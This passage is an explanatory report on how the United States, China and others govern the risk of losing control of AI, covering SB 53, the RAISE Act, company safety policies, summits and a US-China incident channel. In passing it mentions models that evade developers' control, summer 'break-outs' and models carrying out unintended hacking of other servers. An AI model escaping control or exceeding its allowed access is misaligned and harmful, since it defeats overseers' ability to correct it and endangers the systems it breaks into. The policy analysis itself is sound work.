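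The staff letter of June 2024 had asked for much the same protection, so researchers probably had more influence on this law than on any federal policy. Encode, a non-profit that co-sponsored SB 53, later helped organise *Pacing the Frontier*. In December 2025 Trump ordered federal officials to curb state AI laws, but Zhang and colleagues point out that in general only Congress can override such laws.

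In China, senior scientists raised the risk, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested models for it. So far this has led mostly to guidance. In February 2025 the national emergency plan listed AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as an area for public monitoring. The government's AI Safety Governance Framework, drafted in 2024, added preventing loss of control to its principles a year later. Zhang and colleagues recommend that regulators require companies to test for catastrophic risks, which implies that this isn't yet mandatory.

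| Rule | Binding on companies? | What it does about loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| China's measures on generative AI (2023) | Yes | Nothing specific |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework (three editions since 2024) | No | Names the danger and recommends ways to prevent it |
| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Yes | Makes large developers publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risk, and report incidents that put lives in imminent danger within 24 hours |
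| New York's RAISE Act (in force from January 2027) | Yes | Requires a similar plan, and reports within 72 hours |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice (2025) | The Act is, the Code is optional | Makes developers of the most capable models assess and reduce large-scale risks; the Code names loss of control as one |
| White House accord (2026) | No | Asks for monitoring, internal checks, outside auditors and a board committee |

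Neither China's nor America's national government makes companies test whether a model could escape control. California and New York require large developers to say what they would do about that risk, so it is misleading to say that China has rules on it and America has none. The penalties are small, at most $1 million in California and $3 million for repeated offences in New York.

### Whether researchers' voices matter

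A sceptic can make a good case that researchers have little influence on how AI is governed. Governments made rules on companion chatbots without researchers calling for them. China's company researchers kept quiet, but the state still built a system for checking models before release because it had the power and its own reasons to do so. In the United States, more than 1,000 employees and the heads of several rival companies asked for a slowdown, and the president refused. Governments also seem to respond faster to accidents than to arguments. The White House accord has a clause about unintended hacking because models had just done this, and Chinese officials restricted OpenClaw within months of its becoming popular.

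On the opposite view, a risk that has not yet harmed anyone gets a rule only if credible people insist that it is real. SB 53 lists weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade their developers' control, dangers that people in American laboratories had been discussing for years. It doesn't list unemployment, and *Pacing the Frontier* doesn't mention it either. China's 31 categories, by contrast, closely match the worries of its officials.

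Europe's experience supports this second view. The European Union has few frontier companies, but it adopted binding obligations for the most capable models, and its Code of Practice, which Bengio helped to draft, covers loss of control and harmful manipulation of people's behaviour. A government can therefore act on researchers' concerns even if the researchers work elsewhere, so China could regulate loss of control even if engineers in Beijing say little about it.

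The second argument seems stronger for future dangers, and the first for harms with visible victims. In either case, researchers appear to have much more influence over which dangers a government takes seriously than over whether the resulting rule is binding, which depends on the political system. China could provide a good test. It already registers and tests models, so adding tests for dangerous abilities would be a smaller step there than in the United States. If China adds them while company researchers stay silent, that would show that the professors' influence was enough to bring about the change.

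### What companies promise and publish

The concerns of researchers at American laboratories have led most directly to promises by the laboratories themselves. In a frontier safety policy, a developer names dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, explains how it will test for them, and commits to specific safeguards if a model passes a threshold. Anthropic published the first in September 2023 with help from METR, and twelve companies had one by December 2025.

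Chinese companies have made similar promises. In May 2024, Z.ai, MiniMax and 01.ai were among 20 companies that promised at a summit in Seoul to publish such a policy. None of the three has done so, according to Zhang and colleagues. Western companies have a mixed record as well. Eight of the 20 signatories had failed to publish a policy, which suggests that five of the other 17 also broke the promise.

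Chinese companies also publish fewer test results. Concordia found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published any risk evaluations. DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models can copy themselves or carry out cyberattacks, but has kept the results private. A state research institute does some of this work instead. In November 2025, it reported on 15 Chinese models that write code and rated two of them high risk, partly because amateurs could use them to produce complete attack programs.

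Independent ratings show a gap too, but it doesn't follow national borders neatly. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, asks outside experts to grade companies on safety. In its December 2025 index, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Meta, Elon Musk's xAI, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba all received grades in the D range. The index relies heavily on what companies disclose, so companies that test in private lose marks. Still, the low grades for Meta and xAI suggest that American researchers in general aren't responsible for the better policies. The three leaders are the companies with the strongest ties to the AI safety community.

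A company can also change its published policy when the policy becomes inconvenient. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, arguing that one company stopping alone would achieve little. METR's policy director feared a "frog-boiling effect", in which the danger rises gradually without a clear threshold that forces anyone to act. Nine months later Anthropic voluntarily delayed a model, which is to its credit, but a company can cut short a voluntary delay more easily than one required by law. Zhang and colleagues cite the episode as a reason for China to put such policies into regulation rather than copy the voluntary American version.

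### Summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

Researchers' concerns about catastrophe got their widest official hearing at international summits, though later summits focused on other subjects. At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, the United States and China both signed the declaration, and governments commissioned an international scientific report on AI risks, which Bengio chairs. At the Seoul summit in 2024, AI companies made safety promises.

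By the time France hosted the summit in February 2025, it had been renamed the AI Action Summit. The American vice-president, J. D. Vance, said there that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". Sixty countries, including China, signed a declaration on inclusive and ethical AI, but the United States and Britain refused. China had been a guest at Bletchley, but a few months after the French summit its premier presented a 13-point plan for global AI governance at the Shanghai conference.

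India's AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 moved the agenda towards questions that researchers in India and Africa have long asked, such as who gets access to computing power and whether AI works in people's own languages. Participants at an African summit in Kigali in April 2025 had already discussed AI's effects on employment, which the American staff letters leave out. Dozens of countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which called for trustworthy AI but was not binding.

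The broader agenda is fairer to countries that will never train a frontier model, but it drew attention away from loss of control just as models were becoming capable enough to make it plausible. After the summer's break-outs, attention returned to that risk mainly through talks between the United States and China.

### Beijing's response to the slowdown

In his essay, Amodei invited China to cooperate but also described a Chinese lead in AI as a grave danger to the world. He wanted to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips so that democracies could slow down without losing their lead. On 14 September, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). The state-run Global Times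 was harsher, calling the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026).

To China's leaders, a slowdown that leaves the US chip restrictions in place looks like an agreement to stay behind. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on safety would mean while the United States limits China's computing power. If, as Chan argues, China's leaders think takeoff is far away, they also have little to gain from slowing down while their companies are trying to catch up.

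China nevertheless updated its own guidance on the same dangers. In the week after the foreign ministry's reply, officials published a third edition of the AI Safety Governance Framework, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026). It covers autonomous agents, cyberattacks by frontier models and recursive self-improvement, the process that had alarmed Amodei. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia said that Amodei and the Chinese government had more in common than people assume. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment said that regulators had shifted their focus over the year from the content AI produces to the actions it takes, though she doubted that either country was ready for a real loss of control.

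US President Donald Trump also rejected a slowdown. AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that before meeting Xi Jinping in late September, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Xi said in Washington that people must always keep AI under human control. After the meeting, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it led China by at least a year.

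Each government can point to the other as its reason for not slowing down. As Derek Thompson describes the American argument, the United States must slow down but can't unless China does, and China won't. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Thompson that this dilemma is real, but he doubts that the first country to build superintelligence would gain permanent dominance, the assumption that makes the dilemma so frightening. He said nuclear security specialists find it very hard to believe that AI could simply neutralize another country's nuclear weapons. If they are right, coming second would be less disastrous than many officials think, and both countries could be more cautious.

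### Where the worries overlap

Some AI risks worry only one of the two governments, which leaves them nothing to negotiate about. The United States won't help China stop chatbots from discussing Tiananmen Square, and China won't slow its companies to prevent a takeoff that it considers distant. Agreement is more likely on dangers that threaten both countries regardless of what they believe about AGI, and Chan thinks cyberattacks and runaway systems are the best candidates.

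China is very worried about cyberattacks. The head of its main security agency has warned that AI-led attacks could reach critical infrastructure, and cited recent OpenAI and Anthropic models. An American security company used AI to build an experimental tool that could rapidly take over accounts on WeChat, which has 1.4 billion monthly users. But the Chinese and American governments both want such tools. They might agree to keep them from criminals and terrorists but are unlikely to give up their own.

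A runaway system is an easier subject, because no government gains from a model it can't control. It also requires less agreement about the future, since people who think superintelligence is a century away can still object to software that breaks into other companies' servers. At the summit, the two sides took a small step of this kind by agreeing to set up a channel for AI incidents and planning a dialogue on AI for November, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Trump also said he was "not looking to open it up", so the Americans may share little about how their models work.

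How useful such a channel is will depend partly on people at the companies, because a government can only warn another about what it knows, and the first person to notice a model behaving strangely will probably be an engineer. China requires companies to report security incidents, and California gives large developers 24 hours to report the most urgent ones, but someone has to recognise the incident and tell a manager first. Engineers who regard loss of control as an American marketing story may take longer to recognise it, and those who fear for their careers may hesitate to report it. Researchers who stay quiet could therefore matter more in an emergency than they have in the writing of rules.
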